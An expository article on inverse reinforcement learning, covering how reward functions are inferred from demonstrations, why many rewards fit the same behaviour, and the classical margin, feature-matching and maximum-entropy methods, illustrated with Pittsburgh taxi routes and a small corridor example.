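# Inverse reinforcement learning: recovering reward functions, dense rewards and reward distributions from demonstrations

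## What does inverse reinforcement learning set out to do?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each step of a task with a number, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts from the behaviour and infers the reward function. Researchers use IRL to study how people and animals choose, and to train machines on tasks whose goals are hard to write as a formula.

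For *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. A trace shows which streets a driver took but not why. The researchers assumed that each driver was trading off time, safety, stress, fuel, maintenance and other factors, and they set out to recover that trade-off from the traces. They expressed the result as penalties in seconds: one per mile for each type of road, one for each kind of turn, and a flat 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which counts against routes made of many short streets.

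### The problem on a road map

The usual way to describe such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). In Pittsburgh, its states are the 300,000 or so road segments a taxi can be on, and its actions are the 900,000 or so transitions between segments at intersections. Transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each next state from the current state and action. They are trivial on this road map, since a driver who turns into a street ends up in that street. The reward function $r(s,a)$ scores taking action $a$ in state $s$, and here it is always negative. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. Ziebart and colleagues added up the rewards along each route, which amounts to setting $\gamma$ to 1. That works because every trip ends, and the negative rewards stop at the destination.

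The IRL problem starts from this description, but without the reward function. Given a set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions with no rewards attached, the task is to find the reward function that the behaviour was serving. Whoever produced the demonstrations is called "the expert", who may be a person, an animal or another model and need not be especially skilled. As stated, the problem has far too many solutions. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every route equally good, so it fits any driver's behaviour.

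A driver's choice at one junction can illustrate several more terms. The driver is going to the airport and can take the highway, for a total reward of −10 over the rest of the trip, or the river road, for −11. Neither road offers any further choice. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state; this driver takes the highway on 73% of trips. The return is the discounted sum of rewards along one trajectory, so it is −10 for a highway trip and −11 for a river trip. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. The Q-values here are also −10 and −11, because nothing after the turn is random. The value $V(s)$ is the expected return before the driver chooses a road, which is 0.73 × (−10) + 0.27 × (−11) = −10.27. The advantage is the Q-value minus the value, and measures how much better an action is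 than the driver's average behaviour in that state. It is +0.27 for the highway and −0.73 for the river road.

The occupancy measure describes a whole way of driving at once. It records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted:

$$d_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}(s_t=s,\ a_t=a)\Big]$$

Multiplying each entry of the occupancy measure by the reward for that state-action pair and summing the results gives the policy's expected return. Two drivers with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same expected return under every reward function, which is useful when the reward is unknown.

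Behaviour cloning uses demonstrations without involving rewards. A programmer trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state, as one would train a classifier on labelled examples. For the taxis, the policy predicts the next turn from the current road segment and the destination. The method does not assume that the driver was optimising anything, and it is good enough for some tasks.

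### An expert who is only roughly consistent

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour. The obvious assumption, that the expert always takes the action with the highest Q-value, doesn't fit real records. Two drivers at the same junction, bound for the same airport, will sometimes turn different ways. Under this assumption, the expert takes only one action in each state unless there is an exact tie, so the model gives one of those two trips a probability of zero. Rawat and Rust (2026) call this a problem of statistical degeneracy in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics.

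Most of the field replaces the strict optimiser with a noisily rational expert, who takes better actions more often but not always. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its Q-value:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a}\exp Q(s,a)$$

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

The Q-values and values in these formulas are "soft" versions of the ordinary ones, with the logarithm of the sum of exponentials replacing the maximum. This logarithm is slightly larger than the best Q-value, and close to it when one action is far better than the rest. Since $V$ and $Q$ are defined in terms of each other, an algorithm has to solve for them together, typically by starting from a guess and applying the formulas repeatedly until the numbers stop changing.

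At the airport junction the soft value is $\log(e^{-10}+e^{-11})$, or about −9.69. The probability of taking the highway is then $\exp(-10+9.69)$, or about 73%, as given above. The ordinary value of the same behaviour was −10.27. The gap of 0.58 is the entropy of the driver's choice, a measure of how unpredictable the choice is. The soft value includes that entropy as if it were a reward.

Taking the logarithm of the first formula gives $\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, which is the (soft) advantage. So with enough recorded trips, we can compute the advantage of each turn at a junction from how often it is taken, but recovering the rewards from these advantages is hard.

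The formulas also simplify for routes on a road map. If transitions are certain and there is no discounting, the probability of a whole route is the product of the probabilities of its turns. Every intermediate $V$ cancels in this product, leaving the exponential of the route's total reward divided by a constant that is the same for all routes between the same two points. Two such routes with equal total reward are therefore equally likely, and each unit reduction in total reward makes a route about 2.7 times less likely. Ziebart and colleagues fitted this model to the taxi data.

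The general version of the formula divides every Q-value by a temperature $\sigma$, which the formulas above set to 1. As $\sigma$ falls towards zero, the expert's choice approaches always picking the best action, and as $\sigma$ grows, it approaches a uniformly random choice. Setting $\sigma$ to 1 loses no generality, because dividing all rewards by $\sigma$ has the same effect, but it does affect how to interpret a recovered reward. If the two roads cost 20 and 22 instead of 10 and 11, the driver takes the highway 88% of the time. Large recovered costs may therefore mean that a driver cares a great deal, or only that the driver is very consistent, and we can't tell which from the size of the costs.

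### Two reasons to want the reward

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which gave the field its first algorithms, offered two motivations. The scientific one was that reinforcement learning and related methods might serve as "potential models for human and animal learning", and any such model needs a reward function. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list bee foraging and songbird vocalisation as examples. A biologist may be fairly sure that a bee cares about nectar, distance and danger without knowing how it weighs them against each other. Inferring those weights from the bee's flights is the same problem as inferring how much weight a taxi driver gives to avoiding a left turn.

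The other motivation was the engineering goal of building an "intelligent agent that can behave successfully in a particular domain". For some tasks the reward is obvious. In chess it is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and programs trained on that signal play better than any human. In driving, however, it is hard to specify exactly how the things a driver wants should trade off against each other, as Abbeel and Ng pointed out in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). A competent driver can still demonstrate the task without being able to state the trade-off.

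If the aim is competent driving, one reason to learn the driver's rewards rather than copy the driver's actions is that, in Ng and Russell's words, "the reward function often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior". In the taxi data, Ziebart and colleagues described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate or number of hard left turns, and assumed that a driver's weights on those counts do not depend on the destination. The same 22 weights therefore cover every trip in the city. A policy written out as a table needs a probability for each of the 900,000 transitions and works for only one destination. Covering all 300,000 possible destinations would take up to 270 billion entries.

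*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applies the same arithmetic to a network of about 200 million road segments. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, a table of rewards that serves every destination grows in proportion to $SA$, while a table of policies grows in proportion to $S^2A$. Google's engineers therefore computed the learned reward of every road once, stored the results, and used a fast graph search to find the best route when a user asked for one. A learned policy would have had to run at every step of every request. In tests across the whole network, the system predicted the exact route of about 50% of car trips with the learned rewards, up from about 43% for a hand-designed combination of travel time and penalties.

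The word "often" in Ng and Russell's claim matters, because a reward is a short description of behaviour only for someone who already has a map and a way of planning on it, which supply everything the reward leaves out. For a single fixed destination, a table of rewards with one entry per action is no smaller than a table of the policy. Reward models can also be large. According to Rawat and Rust, the Google model had 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips. The claim looks strongest where one set of preferences has to serve many goals or changing conditions. If a bridge closes, a cloned policy may keep heading for it, while a planner with the old reward and the new map finds the detour. However, that benefit depends on recovering the right reward, and rewards that fit the old trips equally well can lead to different detours.

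### Origins in control theory and economics

Researchers studied this problem before it was called inverse reinforcement learning. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked when a linear control rule is optimal, meaning that it minimises some quadratic cost. Engineers came to call this inverse optimal control. Economists approached the problem by inferring preferences from choices. Daniel McFadden showed how to do this for one-off choices among a few options in 1973, and in 1987 John Rust (who also co-wrote the 2026 survey) extended the approach to sequences of choices in which each decision affects the next. This work became known as dynamic discrete choice. It belongs to what economists call structural estimation, which infers the preferences and beliefs that produce behaviour, whereas a "reduced-form" model only summarises the behaviour.

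Machine learning took up the question last. Russell (1998) posed it in the three-page *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, he and Ng characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They proposed three methods for picking one of these functions. Two apply when the expert's whole policy is known, and the third applies in the more realistic case where only a finite set of trajectories is available. They tested the methods on simple problems.

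The economic and machine-learning traditions developed largely separately but arrived at nearly the same mathematics. Both describe the task as an MDP and search over reward functions in an outer loop, while an inner loop works out how someone with each reward would behave. Both also use the exponential formula for noisily rational choice, but they interpret it differently. In Rust's model, the driver is a strict optimiser who sees things the researcher cannot, such as a double-parked lorry or a passenger in a hurry. If these unseen influences add a random amount to the reward of each action, and the amounts follow the bell-like Gumbel (type 1 extreme value) distribution, then the driver's choices look random to the researcher and follow the formula exactly. The machine-learning interpretation has no unseen influences. The expert prefers varied behaviour for its own sake, so the entropy bonus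 in the soft value is part of the goal.

Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own behaviour, and the economic account does seem more believable for taxi drivers. The choice between the two accounts hardly matters for predicting routes on the same map, since both give identical probabilities. It matters more for judging how well off the drivers are. On the economic account, the extra 0.58 at the airport junction is a real benefit, the average gain from being able to react to what they see on the day.

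The two fields also want the reward for different purposes. Economists mostly want to predict how people will respond to an untried policy and whether it will leave them better off. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has seldom changed it, so economists cannot observe the effect of a cut directly in past data. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then simulated the market under other taxes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Machine-learning researchers mostly want an agent that performs the task. If a recovered reward leads to good routes, an engineer can often tolerate some errors in it. An economist setting a new toll needs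 a more accurate reward, because a wrong one can fit every recorded trip perfectly and still give the wrong forecast.

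## Why do the same demonstrations fit many reward functions?

A recorded choice shows only how the chosen action compared with the alternatives at that moment, and many reward functions produce the same comparisons. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that any constant reward, including zero, fits anything a perfectly optimising expert might do. A reward of 1 for whatever the expert did in each state and 0 for anything else also fits perfectly, but it contains no more information than a behaviour-cloned policy.

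Doubling every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged, because it doubles every return. For a noisily rational expert, doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving the temperature $\sigma$, so behaviour alone does not reveal the scale of the rewards.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a much larger family of equivalent rewards. They were studying reward shaping, in which a programmer gives a learner extra rewards on the way to a distant goal. Their method starts from any function $\Phi(s)$ of the state, called a potential. Each step then earns the original reward plus the discounted potential of the next state, minus the potential of the current one:

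$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

To see why this leaves the best policies unchanged, add up the new rewards over the first $T$ steps of a trajectory:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r'_t=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t+\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials between the first and last states cancel, because step $t$ adds $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$ and the next step subtracts it. The last term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, goes to zero as $T$ grows if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the task ends in a terminal state, the potential there must be zero. The sum is then the original return minus $\Phi(s_0)$. Since $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for all trajectories from the same starting state, subtracting it doesn't change how policies rank.

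An expert moves along a corridor of three squares, A, B and G. At A and B, the expert can either move one square towards G or wait. Entering G earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, everything else earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The best policy is to keep moving, which gives $V(B)=1$ and $V(A)=0.9\times1=0.9$.

We can now use these values as the potential, with zero at G. Moving from A earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and moving from B earns 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0. Waiting earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09 at A and 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 at B. Small penalties for waiting have replaced the reward for reaching G, but the best policy is still to keep moving. Each new reward is the action's advantage under the old reward. This turns a sparse reward, which is non-zero only at a rare moment of success, into a dense one, from which a learner can tell at every step whether its last action was good.

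Bonuses that do not come from a potential can change the best policy, and Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to them. Suppose a programmer tries to encourage progress by adding a reward of 0.2 for every step that ends at B. Waiting at B forever is then worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 + … = 2, twice the reward for entering G, so the learner never leaves. A potential of 0.2 at B avoids this by adding 0.18 on arrival from A, subtracting 0.02 for each step of waiting, and subtracting 0.2 on departure.

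### All the rewards that fit a perfect expert

The feasible reward set contains every reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal. For an expert who always picks a best action, it includes more than shaped and rescaled copies of the true reward. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe the set with linear conditions. A reward belongs to it if we can find a number $v(s)$ for each state such that

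$$r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\le v(s)$$

for every action, with equality for the actions that the expert takes.

If the rewards for moving in the corridor stay at 0 from A and 1 from B, the equalities force $v(A)=0.9$ and $v(B)=1$. The inequalities then allow any reward up to 0.09 for waiting at A and up to 0.1 for waiting at B. An expert who never waits could therefore have a small positive reward for waiting or an arbitrarily large penalty.

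*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) also shows that only shaping and positive rescaling are guaranteed to preserve the best policies whatever the transition probabilities are. In the corridor those probabilities are fixed, and many other changes are harmless, such as lowering the reward for waiting at B from 0 to −5.

Kim and colleagues consider only non-negative rewards that sum to 1, which fixes the scale and excludes the zero reward. The constant reward still fits the demonstrations. Another demonstrator adds conditions, so it can shrink the set of rewards that fit but not enlarge it. A researcher who wants a single reward still needs a rule for choosing one.

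### All the rewards that fit a noisy expert

A noisily rational expert reveals more than a perfect one. The frequency of each action shows how much better it is than the others, while a perfect expert's choices show only which action is best. Some ambiguity remains even so, and Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and choose any function $V(s)$ at all. With $\sigma$ set to 1, the reward

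$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

produces exactly that policy, with $V$ as its soft value.

Moving the last term to the left-hand side turns that side into the soft Q-value, so $Q(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)$. Taking exponentials and summing over the actions gives $\exp V(s)$, because the probabilities sum to 1. The logarithm of this sum is $V(s)$, as the definition of the soft value requires. The soft equations have only one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1, so $V$ must be that solution, and the policy is $\exp(Q-V)=\pi$. Conversely, any reward that fits has its own soft value function, and rearranging $\pi=\exp(Q-V)$ puts the reward into the form above.

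The formula therefore covers every reward that fits the demonstrations, and any two of them differ only by potential-based shaping. Economists had this result first. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits it to a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar.

Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. On the Pittsburgh road map, a reward function has about 900,000 entries, one per transition. Even if we knew exactly how drivers bound for one destination choose at every junction, we would have only about 600,000 independent numbers, because the probabilities at each of the 300,000 road segments must sum to 1. That leaves about 300,000 values free, one for each segment. Ziebart and colleagues removed most of that freedom by giving the reward function only 22 weights, but they could not confirm this assumption about the drivers from the GPS traces alone.

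As a smaller example, suppose an expert in the corridor moves 90% of the time and waits 10% of the time at both A and B. Each row below gives a reward function that produces exactly this behaviour under a different assumption. The discount factor is still 0.9.

| Assumption | Move from A | Wait at A | Move from B | Wait at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $V$ is zero everywhere | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
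| Waiting is worth zero | 2.20 | 0 | 22.92 | 0 |
| Moving is worth zero | 0 | −2.28 | 0 | −2.29 |
| The two rewards at each square sum to zero | 1.90 | −1.90 | 2.08 | −2.08 |
| The reward depends only on the square | −2.79 | −2.79 | −2.55 | −2.55 |

These rewards suggest very different motives. If waiting has zero reward, its only drawback is delay, which reduces the value of all later rewards by 10%. The prize at G then has to be about 23 to explain why the expert waits so rarely. If moving has zero reward, there is no prize and the expert just dislikes waiting. If the reward depends only on the square, the expert wants to get out of the corridor. But in every row, the Q-value of moving exceeds that of waiting by log 9, or about 2.20. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that the policy depends only on such differences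 between Q-values.

More recordings from the same corridor would not help us choose among the rows or tell whether the waiting was a preference or a mistake. They could not even provide evidence against the assumption of noisy rationality because, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), any policy that gives every action a positive probability is rationalised by some reward.

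### How much each kind of data leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) turned this kind of analysis into a general method in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat each type of data as something that could be computed from the true reward, and ask which changes to the reward would leave the data unchanged. These changes, called the data's invariances, divide all reward functions into classes, and no amount of that data can distinguish two rewards in the same class.

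Skalse and colleagues let rewards depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action, which creates an extra kind of ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. A reward of 1 in both cases has the same expected value as a reward of 0 in one and 2 in the other, so observing behaviour cannot distinguish the two reward functions. They call a change that preserves this expected value a redistribution. It can also give an impossible transition any reward.

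With unlimited data, they found the following:

- The Q-values of a known policy determine the reward up to redistribution.
- A noisily rational policy determines it up to redistribution and potential-based shaping. This holds whether the expert uses soft Q-values or ordinary ones.
- Trajectories sampled from a noisily rational policy also leave open the rewards of transitions that the expert can never reach.
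- A policy that spreads its choices over all the best actions, and only those, leaves open every change that keeps the same actions best, including rescaling.

Comparisons can reveal more about a reward function than demonstrations can. Suppose people repeatedly judge which of two trajectory fragments is better, and err more often when the returns are close. With unlimited data and exactly the right model of those errors, the judgements determine the reward of every possible transition. This works because the error rates show how far apart two returns are, whereas error-free comparisons would reveal only their order.

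Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is used for. Skalse and colleagues say an application tolerates an ambiguity if every reward in the class gives it the same result. Finding the best policy in the original environment tolerates both shaping and redistribution, so any reward that fits a noisily rational expert will work. In a different environment, those rewards may lead to different best policies.

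Combining two kinds of data helps if each rules out rewards that the other allows. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities about the reward within a single environment, and suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

### Observations that identify the true reward

In a single environment, the reward is hard to identify because a Q-value combines the immediate reward with the value of what comes next. A second setting that changes this future value can separate the two. Cao and colleagues proved that the behavior of two noisily rational experts with the same reward, but different discount factors or transition probabilities, generally determines that reward up to an added constant. The settings must differ enough that, whenever potential-based shaping in one changes the rewards in exactly the same way as shaping in the other, at least one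 of the two potentials is constant.

The corridor meets this condition for discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. Suppose a second, less patient expert has the same reward as the first but a discount factor of 0.5. If waiting is worth zero and the prize at G is about 23, each step of delay halves the prize's value, and this expert waits at B only about once in 100,000 steps. If moving is worth zero and waiting is penalized, the expert still waits about 10% of the time. A few dozen observations at B would distinguish these two explanations.

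Discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89 would also satisfy the theorem, but they would make the equations for the reward nearly degenerate, so small errors in the estimated policies would become large errors in the reward. The theorem also requires both experts to have exactly the same reward, which is a strong assumption for two different people. One person observed before and after a road closure may be a safer case. A second environment does provide a check that a single one can't, since there may be no reward that fits both sets of behaviour.

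A deadline can also narrow down which rewards fit the demonstrations. Only a final payoff follows the last step, and Cao and colleagues assume that payoff is known, so the expert's choices at that step directly reveal the differences between immediate rewards. Earlier choices then reveal how the expert values the future. This works only if the reward stays the same throughout, the expert can reach every state at some common time, and the available sequences of actions lead to sufficiently varied mixtures of states.

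Another approach is to restrict what the reward can depend on. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward depends only on the state, behaviour in a deterministic environment identifies it up to a constant, as long as choices link all the states together. Two states are linked if the expert can reach either one from the same state by choosing different actions, or if a chain of such links connects them. The corridor satisfies this condition, so its table has only one state-based reward once we set the reward for staying at G to zero. But this is the true reward only if the expert doesn't care which action leads out of a square. A state-based reward can't represent the taxi drivers' aversion to certain turns, for example.

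### Conventions that select one reward

Economists usually deal with the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. In Rust's 1987 study of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing the engine. Kang shows why one known reward per state is enough. If the anchor action $a_0$ earns zero, the formula for noisily rational choice turns into an equation with no unknown rewards in it:

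$$V(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a_0)\,V(s')-\log\pi(a_0\mid s)$$

In the corridor with waiting as the anchor, this becomes $V=0.9V+2.30$ at both squares, so $V$ is about 23, and the other rewards follow from this value.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* extends the idea from one action to a whole reference policy $\mu$. The observer specifies the average reward that $\mu$ earns in each state, and zero is the simplest choice. To find the reward in that case, first treat $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ as if it were the reward. Then calculate the ordinary Q-values of the reference policy under it, and subtract their average in each state:

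$$r(s,a)=Q^{\mu}(s,a)-\sum_{b}\mu(b\mid s)\,Q^{\mu}(s,b)$$

This gives the advantage of each action over the reference policy. A reference policy that always waits reproduces the "waiting is worth zero" row of the table. One that chooses actions at random gives the row in which the rewards at each square sum to zero.

The same calculation can identify the true reward or just select a convenient one, depending on where the anchor's value comes from. If a bus company knows what a new engine costs, fixing the reward of replacement adds a fact that the maintenance records lack. If an analyst sets the reward of doing nothing to zero because some number is needed, the result is one row of the table, which may not be the true reward. Kang calls the anchor assumption "a *normalization*, not a restriction". This is right in that, for any possible policy, there is a reward with a zero anchor that fits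 it. For the same reason, a good fit is no evidence that the anchor's true value is zero.

Separate outcome data can replace the convention with a measurement. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* considers a second dataset from people who follow the same policy as the expert, recording states and the outcomes that followed. If those outcomes measure the reward on average, their mean in each state is the number the method needs. In medicine, for instance, historical outcomes under standard care could provide this number.

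In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) choose, from all the rewards that fit, the one with the smallest average square over the states and actions that the expert visits in the long run. This reward is unique, and the choice doesn't single out any action. They first estimate the policy $\pi$ by behaviour cloning, then subtract from $\log\pi$ as much as potential-based shaping can account for.

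Belomestny and colleagues prove that, with this choice, errors in the cloned policy carry over to the reward with little amplification. The reward error shrinks as the number of recorded steps grows, at a rate that depends on how many numbers describe a state and how smoothly the Q-values vary. For four numbers per state and Q-values with two degrees of smoothness, the squared error falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors, even if it knows the shaping term in advance.

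However, this precision applies to a target the researchers chose. In the abstract, they describe the method as resolving the ambiguity, but in the body of the paper they more carefully present the step as "selecting a canonical representative". Adding a constant to every reward is a form of shaping, so the smallest reward always averages zero over the expert's long-run behaviour. A taxi driver who loves the job and one who hates it would therefore both be assigned an average reward of zero.

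Any convention will do for comparing policies, as long as the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that all the rewards that fit a noisily rational expert then agree on how much better one policy is than another. In the corridor, waiting once at B before moving is 2.29 worse than moving immediately under every reward in the table. If the discount factor changes to 0.5, the difference becomes 11.46 under the reward that sets waiting to zero, but stays at 2.29 under the one that sets moving to zero.

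## How do the classical methods choose among those rewards?

The conventions above start from an estimate of the expert's whole policy and then select one of the rewards that fit it. The classical IRL algorithms, published between 2000 and 2008, choose a reward while fitting the data, each by a different principle. A small example shows how much their answers can differ. A driver has two roads to work, identical except that one charges a toll, and takes the toll road on 30% of trips. The reward for a trip is an unknown weight on the toll road and zero on the other.

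### The widest margin

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* picks the reward under which the expert's actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. In its basic form, the method assumes that the expert always takes an optimal action and the researcher knows the expert's whole policy and all the transition probabilities. Once the policy is fixed, every Q-value is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so the conditions for the feasible reward set become linear inequalities in the rewards alone. The lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Oh, derive the inequality for rewards that depend only on the state. Every action in a state then earns the same immediate reward, so the next states reached by the expert's action must be, on average, at least as valuable as those reached by any other action.

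To choose among the rewards that satisfy these inequalities, Ng and Russell add up the margins over all states and maximise the sum, minus a penalty on large rewards. With rewards for actions and $a_E$ for the expert's action, the objective is

$$\sum_s\Big[Q(s,a_E)-\max_{a\ne a_E}Q(s,a)\Big]-\lambda\sum_{s,a}|r(s,a)|$$

where no margin may be negative and no reward may exceed a chosen limit. This is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.

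The corridor from the last section shows what sort of reward comes out. The expert always moves, the discount factor is 0.9, and we can limit rewards to between −1 and 1. The sum of the margins works out to

$$0.1\,r(A,\text{move})+0.19\,r(B,\text{move})-r(A,\text{wait})-r(B,\text{wait})$$

With no penalty, the programme sets both rewards for moving to 1 and both rewards for waiting to −1. With $\lambda=0.5$, the rewards for moving fall to 0 and the rewards for waiting stay at −1. Above $\lambda=1$, every reward is 0. The programme never returns the corridor's original reward, which was 1 for entering G and 0 otherwise, because any penalty large enough to raise the rewards for waiting to 0 has already reduced the reward for entering G to 0. The preference for wide margins and small rewards is a convention like those in the last section, and the reward values depend heavily on $\lambda$ and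 the limit.

The method cannot find a useful reward for the toll-road driver. A nonzero weight makes one road strictly worse, which contradicts the driver's use of both, and a zero weight gives a margin of zero. Ziebart and colleagues raised a similar objection to a more elaborate margin method that Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich developed in 2006. When an expert is imperfect, or the model leaves out part of what the expert sees, often no reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than everything else.

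### Matching the expert's features

Ng and Russell's method for recorded trajectories starts with a guessed reward and finds the best policy for it. It then looks for a new reward under which the expert beats all the policies found so far, and repeats. Abbeel and Ng kept this loop but aimed for a policy that performs as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, whatever that reward is.

They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$. In their driving simulator, the features recorded which lane the car was in and how far away the nearest car in that lane was. A policy's feature expectations are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average:

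$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\Big]$$

The policy's expected return is then $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. If the learner's feature expectations are within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, and $w$ has length at most 1, the returns can differ by at most $\epsilon$:

$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu_E|\le\|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|\le\epsilon$$

This holds for every such $w$, so the learner doesn't need to know which one is the expert's.

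The simpler of their two algorithms, the projection method, finds such a policy as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations. Call this point $\bar\mu$.
2. Set the weights to $w=\mu_E-\bar\mu$, which rewards the features that the learner collects too little of.
3. Find the best policy for those weights, and compute its feature expectations.
4. Draw a line from $\bar\mu$ to the new policy's point, and move $\bar\mu$ to the place on it closest to $\mu_E$.
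5. Repeat from step 2 until $\bar\mu$ is within $\epsilon$ of $\mu_E$.

The result is a mixture of the policies found during learning. The learner picks one at random at the start of each trip and follows it to the end.

For the toll-road driver, the only feature is whether a trip is tolled, so $\mu_E=0.3$. If the loop starts with a policy that always takes the free road, $\bar\mu=0$ and the weight is 0.3. The best policy for that weight always takes the toll road. The line from 0 to 1 passes through 0.3, so the loop stops with the right mixture, 30% toll road and 70% free road. If the loop starts with the toll road instead, the weight is −0.7 and the final mixture is the same. The two runs imitate the driver equally well, but the first weight suggests that the driver likes paying tolls and the second that the driver dislikes it, so neither would be safe to use for planning routes in a new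 city.

Abbeel and Ng acknowledged this limit, and their theorems cover only the policy's performance. They proved that the loop ends after a number of rounds roughly proportional to the number of features. If the features can't fully express the true reward, the learner's shortfall grows in proportion to the largest error in representing it.

They also gave an upper bound on how many demonstrations are needed. For 15 features, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return, and 95% confidence, the bound is about 19,000 trajectories. In practice they needed far fewer. One of the researchers drove in the simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. For each style, they ran 30 rounds of the max-margin or projection loop, then inspected the resulting policies and chose one. All five chosen policies resembled the demonstrations. In the "nasty" style, which aimed to hit as many cars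 as possible, the learned driver was in a collision about 13% of the time, compared with 12% for the human.

But matching features leaves a new ambiguity. If a second, identical free road opens, the driver's taking the toll road 30% of the time is consistent with any split of the other 70% between the free roads. Ziebart and colleagues pointed out that many mixtures of policies match the same features, and that Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for choosing among them.

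### The least committed distribution

Ziebart and colleagues took their rule, the principle of maximum entropy, from statistics. Of all the probability distributions that match the known averages, it selects the one with the highest entropy, which is the most spread out. Any other choice would favour some routes without support from the data. The two free roads therefore get a probability of 35% each.

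Let $P(\zeta)$ be the probability of a route $\zeta$, $f_\zeta$ its feature totals, and $\tilde f$ the average totals in the demonstrations. The problem is to maximise

$$-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)f_\zeta=\tilde f,\quad\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)=1$$

The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier to each constraint, here $\theta$ for the features and $c$ for the total probability, and set the derivative with respect to each $P(\zeta)$ to zero:

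$$-\log P(\zeta)-1+\theta\cdot f_\zeta+c=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(\zeta)=\frac{\exp(\theta\cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of the exponentials over all routes. The problem we started from did not mention rewards at all. The multipliers $\theta$ were only there to enforce the match, but they turn out to play the part of reward weights, and the formula is the one for a noisily rational driver on a road map.

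To find $\theta$, we can maximise the average log-probability of the recorded routes, $\theta\cdot\tilde f-\log Z(\theta)$. The derivative of $\log Z$ is the model's own average feature totals, so the gradient is

$$\tilde f-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)f_\zeta$$

or the expert's features minus the model's. When it reaches zero, the features match, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies to the result.

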